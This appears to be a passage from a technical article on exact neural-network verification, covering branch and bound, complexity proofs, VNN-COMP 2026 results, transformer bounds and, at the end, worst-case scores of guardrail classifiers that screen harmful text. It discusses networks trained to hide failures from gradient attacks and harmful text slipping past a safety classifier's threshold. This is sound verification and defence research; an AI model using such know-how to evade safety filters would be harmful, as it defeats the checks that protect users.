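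Wang and colleagues found that this made verification up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. If they stopped early, the bounds they had found were still valid. On several networks, they proved more images safe than Dathathri and colleagues had with their semidefinite method, in about a thousandth of the time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of cases at once.

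The choice of unit to split on can greatly affect the number of cases. In the example, splitting on B narrows the range of A enough to switch A off in one branch. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that most rules for choosing a unit are heuristics that estimate how much each split would improve the bound. A solver can also split the input box. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), this works because a straight line fits a function better over a smaller box. Splitting the input suits networks with few inputs, since halving every side of a box with 784 dimensions would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

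The program α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists seven papers behind it. α,β-CROWN can also propagate bounds through transformers and smooth activation functions, although fixing a smooth function as on or off doesn't make it linear.

### From yes or no to a maximum

Most of these programs answer a yes-or-no question, which can take much less work than finding the maximum. If we ask whether f can exceed 3.5, the interval bound of 3 shows that it can't. If we ask whether f can exceed 1.5, a verifier can stop at x = 0.9, where f = 1.6, without finding the input that maximizes f.

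A solver can find the maximum by repeating the question with different thresholds, as described earlier. Strong and colleagues instead modified the search inside Marabou, a verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm. The original search stops at the first bad input, but their version, MarabouOpt, records the value of that input and continues.

In each branch, MarabouOpt solves a linear program to find an upper bound. If the bound is below the best value found so far, it discards the branch. If the solution satisfies every ReLU exactly, it is a real input and the branch is finished. Otherwise, MarabouOpt splits on another unit. Once every unit in a branch has a fixed state, the linear program is exact, so the search eventually ends.

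Their relaxation leaves out the sloping line above each ReLU and limits the output only by its largest possible value, so it starts with a bound of 3 in the example. Splitting on B gives bounds of 1 and 2. In the second branch, the linear program may return x = 1, which reaches the bound of 2. If it returns some other x, a further split on A leads to x = 1.

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with repeated queries to Marabou and with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program. The table shows how many problems each method solved with a two-hour limit per problem.

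| Problem | Total | MarabouOpt | Repeated questions | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, highest output | 180 | 97 | 82 | 90 |
| Collision avoidance, smallest harmful change | 225 | 174 | 123 | 138 |
| Locating an aircraft on a taxiway, highest output | 180 | 126 | 120 | 180 |
| Handwritten digits, smallest harmful change | 200 | 14 | 29 | 61 |

No method was best throughout. MIPVerify solved 86 problems that no other method solved, and MarabouOpt solved 36 such problems. Asking repeated questions even worked better than MarabouOpt on the digits, and Strong and colleagues could not explain why. The taxiway networks, with at most 128 ReLUs each, were the only ones on which any method solved every problem.

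### Exact feature visualisation

In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) used a mixed-integer program to find the image that most strongly activates each unit of a network trained on handwritten digits. The network had 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each, and it classified 93% of test images correctly. Strong and colleagues later suggested using exact solvers to find out what a hidden unit responds to, and wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt.

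Each problem took less than a second to solve. The resulting images are provably optimal, but the published examples show no recognisable pattern. Fischetti and Jo also tried a preliminary version of gradient ascent, which often failed to find any image with an activation above zero. They give no failure rate, and a more careful search might have done better. Gradient ascent fails in the same way in the example when it starts at x = 0.2, where the slope is zero.

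In this network, even the true maxima are unreadable images. This is informative because, when gradient ascent produces static, one might otherwise suspect that it had stopped at a poor local maximum and that the true maximum would look more meaningful.

A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image makes each pixel fully white if its weight is positive and fully black if its weight is negative, however small the weight is. Pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black in the training data, so training barely changes their random initial weights, and their colours in the best image are close to random. A better solver can't make the image more readable. That requires changing the objective or the input set, for example by penalising unnatural images.

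Fischetti and Jo also searched for the smallest total change to an image that would make the network classify it as a particular wrong digit. They required the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than any other, a constraint that is easy to add to a mixed-integer program. Changing two or three pixels was sometimes enough. They ran 100 of these problems for each of five networks on an ordinary laptop, with a five-minute limit per problem. The table shows the effect of tightening the bounds on each unit beforehand. The average times count unfinished problems as five minutes and exclude the time spent tightening.

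| Hidden units per layer | Solved with basic bounds | Solved with tight bounds | Average time with tight bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97% | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64% | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24% | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7% | 67% | 171.1 s |

The largest of these networks has only 70 hidden units, and networks with 104 and 186 took an hour or more. Solvers have improved a lot since 2017, but searching the whole space of images remains much harder than searching a small box around one image, because fewer units are stable.

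### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether any allowed input makes f reach a given value is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired errors in both halves of the original proof.

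An input that reaches the value would prove a "yes" answer, but Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that such an input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern as the proof, because a linear program can check the answer once we know which units are on. A standard theorem about linear programs guarantees that, if the answer is "yes", an input of reasonable length reaches the value.

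To show that the problem is NP-hard, they encoded 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether we can set some variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" holds if at least one of its three parts is true. Let xᵢ = 1 stand for true and xᵢ = 0 for false, and let each xᵢ vary between 0 and 1. The network adds up two kinds of term:

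- For each variable, it adds |xᵢ − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute. This is largest, at ½, only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, it subtracts a penalty. For the clause above, the penalty is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)). When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.

With n variables, the output cannot exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Finding the maximum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer therefore solves 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues had used a different term, meant to keep the inputs near 0 or 1, but it allowed every value in between.

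A proof of safety has to rule out every input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete. A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, because anyone can check it by running the network. But unless NP and coNP are the same, which most researchers doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. A certificate from branch and bound may have to list a huge number of cases, whereas a single quadratic layer over a ball always has a short certificate.

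Simplifying the network often doesn't make the problem easy. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is still NP-hard with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer. This doesn't contradict the fast method for lines, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time, the exponent in the running time must grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, even for two-layer networks.

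Guaranteeing even an approximate answer can be hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the smallest harmful change, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its components, to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 6.8.

Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem easy, as Sälzer and Lange point out. Stable units don't count towards the limit, since we can replace them with linear functions. If a network has thousands of ReLUs but only ten are unstable on a given box, we have to solve at most 1,024 linear programs.

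### Adding noise to the weights

NP-hardness might depend on rare networks with precisely chosen weights, like those in the 3-SAT construction. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights could make the problem easy. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method, which can take exponential time on specially designed problems but is fast on average once they are slightly perturbed.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) showed that noise doesn't remove the difficulty in general. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. No exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time on every such network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This holds even for networks with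 one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden unit.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum is (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves false. It then uses a known theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most 90% can.

With 1,000 clauses, the maximum is about 333 in the first case and at most 300 in the second. A verifier could tell them apart by checking whether the output can exceed 316.7, which is about 16.7 away from both. Noise in all the weights changes the output by less than 9 on average, even at the most sensitive input. Soltanalian shows that the chance of this noise changing the verifier's answer is below 10⁻⁵⁰. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem. The argument also holds for larger formulas,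 because the gap and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses.

Soltanalian also describes a simpler network that encodes Max-Cut by adding up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph. Its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 equals the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the graph's vertices are split. Any limit on how closely a fast method can approximate Max-Cut therefore also applies to approximating the maximum of a ReLU network.

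The noise theorem is about networks that an adversary chooses, and Soltanalian states that it doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on a typical trained network. Training may leave few unstable units near ordinary inputs, or wide margins between the right label and the wrong ones, and either could make exact verification fast.

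## Measured gaps between gradient attacks and exact answers

On networks small enough for an exact solver, researchers can measure how many failures a gradient attack misses. In the experiments below, the attack missed between almost none and more than two fifths of the vulnerable images, depending on how the network was trained and how much the input could change.

### Images that the attack missed

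Tjeng and colleagues ran their mixed-integer solver and a strong gradient attack on the same image classifiers. For each test image, both methods searched for a change of at most ε per pixel that would produce a wrong label. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the solver determined whether such a change existed for each of the 10,000 test images. It found one for 4.38% of the images, and the attack found one for 4.11%.

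Both figures include the 1.89% of images that the network gets wrong even when they are unaltered. Of the remaining images, 249 were vulnerable, and the attack missed 27 of those, or 11%.

The table gives the results for the digit classifiers by training method. Training on attacks means training on adversarial examples. Training on a bound means minimising an upper bound on the worst-case error, where the bound comes from a linear or semidefinite relaxation. The upper bound in the table counts every image the solver could not prove safe within 20 minutes.

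| Training and network type | ε | Wrong when unchanged | Attack found | Solver found | Upper bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound, small convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Linear bound, large convolutional | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 46 s |
| Attacks, small convolutional | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 136 s |
| Attacks, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
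| Semidefinite bound, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312 s |
| Linear bound, small convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
| Linear bound, small convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
| Linear bound, small convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |

The attack did worse as ε grew. For the small convolutional networks trained on a linear bound, it missed 11% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. The effect of the training method is harder to isolate, because the networks also differ in design and the solver left some images undecided. At ε = 0.1, the gap was largest for the network trained on a semidefinite bound, where the attack missed at least 285 images.

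Tjeng and colleagues also found that the attack nearly always succeeded when a change much smaller than ε was enough to cause a mistake, but its success rate dropped sharply when the smallest such change was close to ε. This is probably because fewer starting points then lead to a failure. The attack used only one random start per image in this analysis, so more starts might have found some of the failures it missed. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could make a network look robust by training it so that the smallest changes that cause mistakes are just under ε.

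The solver's speed depended mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs, those that might be on or off within the box. Two of the small convolutional networks in the table each have 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained on a linear bound had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on attacks had 546 and took 136 seconds. A colour-photograph classifier with 107,496 ReLUs had only about 1,900 unstable ones, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of its images. The attack found failures for 76.52% of the classifier's images and the solver for 77.29%.

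Small changes to a network can make it much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the network trained on a semidefinite bound, set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the upper bound on failures fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The new bound applies only to the altered network.

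An exact method that runs out of time can also find fewer failures than a gradient attack. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the commercial solver Gurobi with the free solver GLPK, they found failures for 3.50% of images on the first network in the table, while the attack found them for 4.11%.

### The smallest harmful change

Another test is how close an attack comes to the smallest change that causes a given mistake. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a gradient attack on ten images of digits to look for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. They then ran Reluplex repeatedly to narrow the true minimum to within 0.001. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units.

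For changes measured by the max norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on a normally trained network. In those cases, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the averages were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum. For both networks, the exact search improved on the attack by about 12% on average.

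Many individual gaps were much larger, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For an image of a 9, the gap was between 21% and 47%, depending on the target label. The attack had started in the wrong direction and stopped at a local optimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true minimum, gradient search found it, but starting with random steps did not help much.

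The 12% average covers only the finished searches, which may have been the easier ones. On the normally trained network, the attack's average change was 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 across all 90. The measured improvement across all 90 was 6%, which understates the true gap because Reluplex had not found the minimum in the unfinished searches.

The attack was better at measuring how much a defence helped. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished on both networks, training on adversarial examples raised the true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The attack's estimates rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of about 4.3. The ratio was nearly right because the attack overestimated the minimum by a similar proportion on both networks.

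### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

When a network is too large for an exact solver, we can still bound its true failure rate from below with an attack and from above with a relaxation.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much of the gap better relaxations could close. They proved that all methods that relax each unit separately, such as CROWN, have the same limit.

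To see why, let

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both coordinates between −1 and 1. If both units are on, f is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, f equals that unit's input, which is also at most 2. So the maximum is 2. Now consider the relaxation. Each unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, so the tightest straight line above each ReLU is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 2, which can reach 3. Neither line can be any lower, so no method that relaxes the units separately can prove a bound below 3.

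Reaching this limit on a real network requires solving linear programs to bound the values of every hidden unit. Salman and colleagues solved them on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows some of the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units each. A range in the table means the exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on some images.

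| Training | ε | Attack found | Exact solver | Best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% |
| Attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% |
| Attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% |
| Linear bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| Linear bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% |

In the first three rows, the attack is closer than the relaxation to the true failure rate, wherever that rate lies in the range. In the last row, the relaxation is closer, off by 0.32 percentage points compared with 2.56 for the attack.

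The best possible relaxation took enormous computation and still didn't close the gap. In the third row, it gave an upper bound of 61.59%, compared with 71.34% for a fast relaxation. Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest harmful change an attack could find with the largest change the relaxations could prove safe. For digit classifiers trained normally or on adversarial examples, the harmful change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the one proved safe. They used only ten images per dataset for this comparison.

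Later verifiers overcome the limit by considering several units together. Branch and bound does this by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, fixing each unit as on or off gives an upper bound of 2 in every case. Verifiers can also add a cutting plane, an inequality that holds for every allowed input but does not follow from any single unit. If y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs in the example, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, and adding it removes the gap immediately. α,β-CROWN uses both techniques.

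In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input set that the verifier has already proved safe and tightens the bounds on hidden units over the rest. The team reports in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this cut the running time by more than half on a problem about the stability of neural network controllers.

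Developers can also train networks to suit the relaxation, as in the last two rows of the table, but this can make a network much less accurate. The network in the last row, which was trained to withstand large changes, gets 39% of unchanged digits wrong.

### Results from 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes 13 verifiers and 24 sets of problems in the main track. Each problem has a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property and a time limit. The verifier must either prove the property or supply a counterexample, an allowed input that violates it.

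α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size did not predict difficulty well. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16. These properties allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

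Two vision transformers (image classifiers built from attention layers) with fewer than 80,000 parameters each were much harder to verify. The benchmark's designers had given them only two or three narrow layers and had replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Each problem allowed every pixel of a small colour photograph to change by up to 1/255. The designers left out images that a simple relaxation could prove safe and images for which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts found a failure. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 images safe within the limit of 100 seconds per image.

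No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 images, so the exact methods revealed no failure that the attack had missed. The safety of the 77 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided is less certain. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 were safe, but false claims of safety are hard to catch on this benchmark because it contains few if any known failures. On two other benchmarks, the judges penalised ACT for ten answers.

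Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN could not solve, 190 came from five image-classifier benchmarks, including one that used vision transformers. Another of these benchmarks used six networks trained to be provably robust, and its designer deliberately included difficult cases. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of that benchmark's 60 problems. An earlier test ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it timed out on 5% of the images. The worst result was for a wide network trained on colour photographs. α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of images safe for that network and timed out on 14.33%, so the true share of safe images could be as high as 74.61%.

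The 2025 competition was smaller, with eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The problems and rules both changed, so the scores do not measure a year's progress. The organisers have proposed adding benchmarks designed to measure it.

### What exact means on a real computer

Most proofs ignore rounding, even though it can make a provably safe network fail. Let the margin of a wrong label be

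f(x) = 0.5 − (ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴),

with x between 0.9 and 1. In real arithmetic this is 0.5 − x, so the margin is at most −0.4 and the network is safe. In single precision, x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ for every allowed x. The computed margin is therefore always 0.5, and the network makes a mistake on every input.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such extreme numbers, although someone could exploit rounding, as Szász and colleagues did. For most networks, rounding matters mainly when the maximum is very close to the danger level. If we can show that rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that the real-number maximum is more than 0.001 below the danger level. This rounding bound must hold for the hardware and order of operations that the deployed network uses.

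The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding errors when running on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, depending on the problem.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that were slightly outside the allowed set. For example, x² + 0.1x cannot exceed 1.1 for x between −1 and 1, but at x = 1.00001 it is about 1.10002. If the judges accepted this input as a counterexample, a tool that correctly proved the bound would appear to be wrong.

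Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The judges run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the judges do not penalise other tools for calling the property true. This makes the judging repeatable, although a borderline input might still give a different result on another computer.

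The judges rejected more than 1,100 answers in the main track for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, accounted for 955 of these, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94 rejected answers and fell from second place in 2025 to fourth. nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

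These counts capture bad counterexamples better than false proofs, because the organisers usually discover a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks partly address this problem. One encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known answers as ReLU networks, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. For now, anyone relying on a "safe" result has to trust the verifier's code, but the organisers hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

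### Where gradient attacks came close

The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a tool for testing how far simple methods can go. It first runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 valid counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 27% as many proofs.

More than half of those counterexamples came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, so the results for individual benchmarks are more informative. The table also includes SobolBox, which samples points spread across the input set and refines the most promising ones by local search. A dash means SobolBox did not enter that benchmark.

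| Benchmark | Numbers in each input | Known failures | SuperSimple found | SobolBox found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 29 | 29 | – |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Encoded 3-SAT puzzles | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | – |

The failure counts for the first four benchmarks are exact, because at least one tool solved every problem. The gradient attack found every failure in the sentence and malware classifiers. It also found all 33 known failures in a benchmark of larger photograph classifiers. However, α,β-CROWN left 40 of that benchmark's problems unsolved, and some of them may contain failures that every tool missed.

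The attack missed more on collision avoidance, even though those networks have only five inputs. The properties there cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds instead of small changes around one input, so a search has more chances to stop at the wrong local maximum. The puzzles also allow each input to vary over its whole range. On both benchmarks SobolBox found more failures than SuperSimple, so a different kind of search can, without any proof, find some failures that a gradient attack misses. But SobolBox did much worse on the sentence classifiers, where it found fewer than a third of the failures.

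The failures in SoundnessBench were chosen to evade gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A gradient attack's success on ordinary image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that it would find failures in a network that may have been trained to hide them.

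## Whether the worst case of a part says anything about the whole model

Exact solvers can handle a single quadratic layer or a modest ReLU network, but not a large language model. A natural shortcut is to compute the worst case of one part of the model, such as its last layer. The exact maximum for that part bounds what it does inside the model only if its input set covers everything the earlier layers can produce, and the bound is useful only if the set contains little else.

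### Reachable activations

Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let h(x) be the activations that the earlier layers produce from an input x, and let g be the component under study, so the model computes g(h(x)). An activation vector is reachable if some allowed x produces it.

Suppose the earlier layers compute a = x and b = 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1, and the component multiplies them. The true maximum of ab is 0.25, at x = 0.5. If we let a and b vary independently from 0 to 1, an exact solver will correctly report a maximum of 1, at a = b = 1. But no x produces that pair, because the reachable activations all lie on the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

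Adding the constraint a + b ≤ 1 shrinks the square to a triangle, and the maximum product over the triangle is exactly 0.25. Most of the triangle is still unreachable, but none of the unreachable points gives a higher product. The set can therefore include unreachable activations, as long as none of them gives a higher value than the reachable maximum.

A set that is too small causes a worse error. If we ran the model only at x = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and joined the activations with a line, the maximum over that line would be 0.16. This is not a bound on the model, because the model's output at x = 0.5 is higher.

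If g stays below the danger level on a set that covers every reachable activation, the model is safe. If g exceeds the danger level somewhere in the set, the model may still be safe, because there may be no input that produces that activation. To show that the model is unsafe, we need to find such an input.

### How slack grows with depth

Small losses between layers can multiply. Suppose a layer turns two numbers p and q into (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Applying it twice gives back p and q, so a stack of 20 such layers also returns p and q. If they start between −1 and 1, they end there too.

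Now suppose we analyse the layers one at a time and pass only a range for each number to the next layer. After one layer, the bound on each number is √2, and every further layer multiplies it by √2. After 20 layers the bound is 1,024 instead of 1. Each step finds the exact maximum over the ranges it receives, so the bound is too large only because those ranges allow combinations of p and q that never occur.

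CROWN avoids this loss because it carries linear functions of the original input through the network. But it still has to replace each nonlinear operation with straight lines, and a transformer has several kinds of nonlinear operation in every block.

### Bounds through a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block reads from the stream and adds its output back. Because the outputs are summed, we can easily isolate what one attention head (a unit that gathers information from other tokens) contributes to a score, but bounding the total is harder. If two heads can each raise the score of a harmful output by up to 3, together they may raise it by as much as 6, or never by more than 3 because they respond to different prompts.

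Bounding the two terms of the addition separately also makes the bound looser. If a block outputs −x, the residual stream afterwards holds x + (−x) = 0. But if x is between −1 and 1, adding the separate ranges of the two terms gives a range of −2 to 2.

Normalisation layers limit how large the bounds can get. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and rescales the vector so that the squares of its d coordinates add up to d. No coordinate can then exceed √(d − 1), however many layers came before. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use this limit in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 768 coordinates per token, so the limit is about 27.7 before the layer applies its learned scaling.

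That limit prevents the explosion in the 20-layer example, but it is loose. One coordinate can reach 27.7 only if all the others are close to zero. A box that allows all 768 coordinates to reach 27.7 at once contains vectors about 28 times as long as any the layer can produce. Normalisation can also magnify small changes. If we ignore a small constant that real networks add for stability, normalisation turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into (−1, 1), so a change of 0.02 in each number becomes a change of 2.

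Attention has a similar built-in limit. A head gives each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, so it can't exceed the largest value. A verifier can compute a tighter bound on the output by requiring the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have values 10 and 9, and each weight is between 0.2 and 0.8. If we bound the weights independently, the upper bound on the output is 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2. If we also require them to add up to 1, it falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8.

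*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute this kind of maximum exactly when each score has a known range. The maximum occurs when tokens whose values are above some cutoff get their highest possible scores and the rest get their lowest. With K tokens, there are only K + 1 cutoffs to check. One test used small networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and allowed changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. Replacing CROWN's softmax step with this calculation raised the share of images proved safe from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

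The computed worst case is exact only if the scores can vary independently, and in a real network they can't, because they all depend on the same input. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better from the score ranges alone, so any improvement requires information about which scores can occur together.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the main difficulty to the attention scores rather than the softmax. Each score is the product of two vectors, a query from one token and a key from the token it attends to. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard if both vectors can vary within boxes, even with two tokens, but takes polynomial time if the query is fixed. The worst case is also easy to compute when each token can only be swapped for one from a list of allowed replacements, which is closer to how people edit text.

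Ataei also shows that methods which bound one operation at a time lose accuracy for the same reason as the separate maxima for a and b: they add up several worst cases instead of finding the worst case of the sum. On every head of GPT-2 small, a method that treats the operations together gave a tighter bound than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The older methods don't guarantee any limit on how loose their bounds may be.

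Certification already weakens by the second layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the token that a GPT-2 head attends to most stays the same when every coordinate of the input vectors can change by up to 0.001, which is a few per cent of the distance to the nearest real token. In the first layer, they certified that the top token stays the same in 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which an attack failed to change it. In the second layer, they certified 47.9% of cases, while the attack failed in 78.1%. CROWN certified 43.5% of cases in the first layer and 0.2% in the second.

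The second-layer results depend on an error estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs. Zhang and colleagues looked for counterexamples in 450 tests and found none. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, another paper from 2026, describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

A component with a good worst case may also matter little to the model. In a toy transformer with two heads, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head's attention was more stable than the other's. But the task was to find a repeated token, which requires attention that changes with the input, and the stable head contributed little. A standard gradient-based rule would have removed the other, more responsive head. Using the certified results instead to choose which head to remove raised average accuracy under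 attack from 78.5% to 84.5% over 20 training runs.

### Joining proofs block by block

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes how proofs about separate blocks can combine into a proof about the whole model. We verify each block on its own input set and prove which outputs it can produce from that set. The results hold for the whole chain if the first input set contains all allowed inputs and every block's outputs lie inside the next block's input set.

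For example, suppose we prove that the first block's output stays between −0.8 and 0.8. A proof about the second block for inputs between −1 and 1 then covers every input that block can receive. If the proof only covered inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, we would have to extend it to a wider range, and the second block's outputs might then fall outside the range covered by the proof about the third.

Ladner and Althoff have not yet completed such a chain for GPT-2. For each layer's set, they used the smallest convex region containing the activations that a sentence and its rewordings produced. This region covers the sampled sentences but not necessarily everything the earlier layers could output. At layer 6, the set was about five times too small. They suggest spending more computation on tighter bounds, enlarging the sets, or retraining the model so that its blocks respond less to small changes.

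### The guardrail classifiers

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct attempt to use a component's exact worst case as evidence about safety. It studies guardrail classifiers, which screen text and block whatever looks harmful. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues trained three of them, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a final activation vector h, computes the score σ(w · h + b), and flags the text as harmful if the score is above a threshold. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1 and always increases, so a larger w · h + b means a higher score.

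Here the dangerous direction is down, because a harmful text with a low score gets through. Kezins and colleagues put a box around the activations of known harmful texts and computed the lowest score anywhere in it. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value of w · h + b is

b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

This is the linear case over a box, so the answer is exact and takes almost no time.

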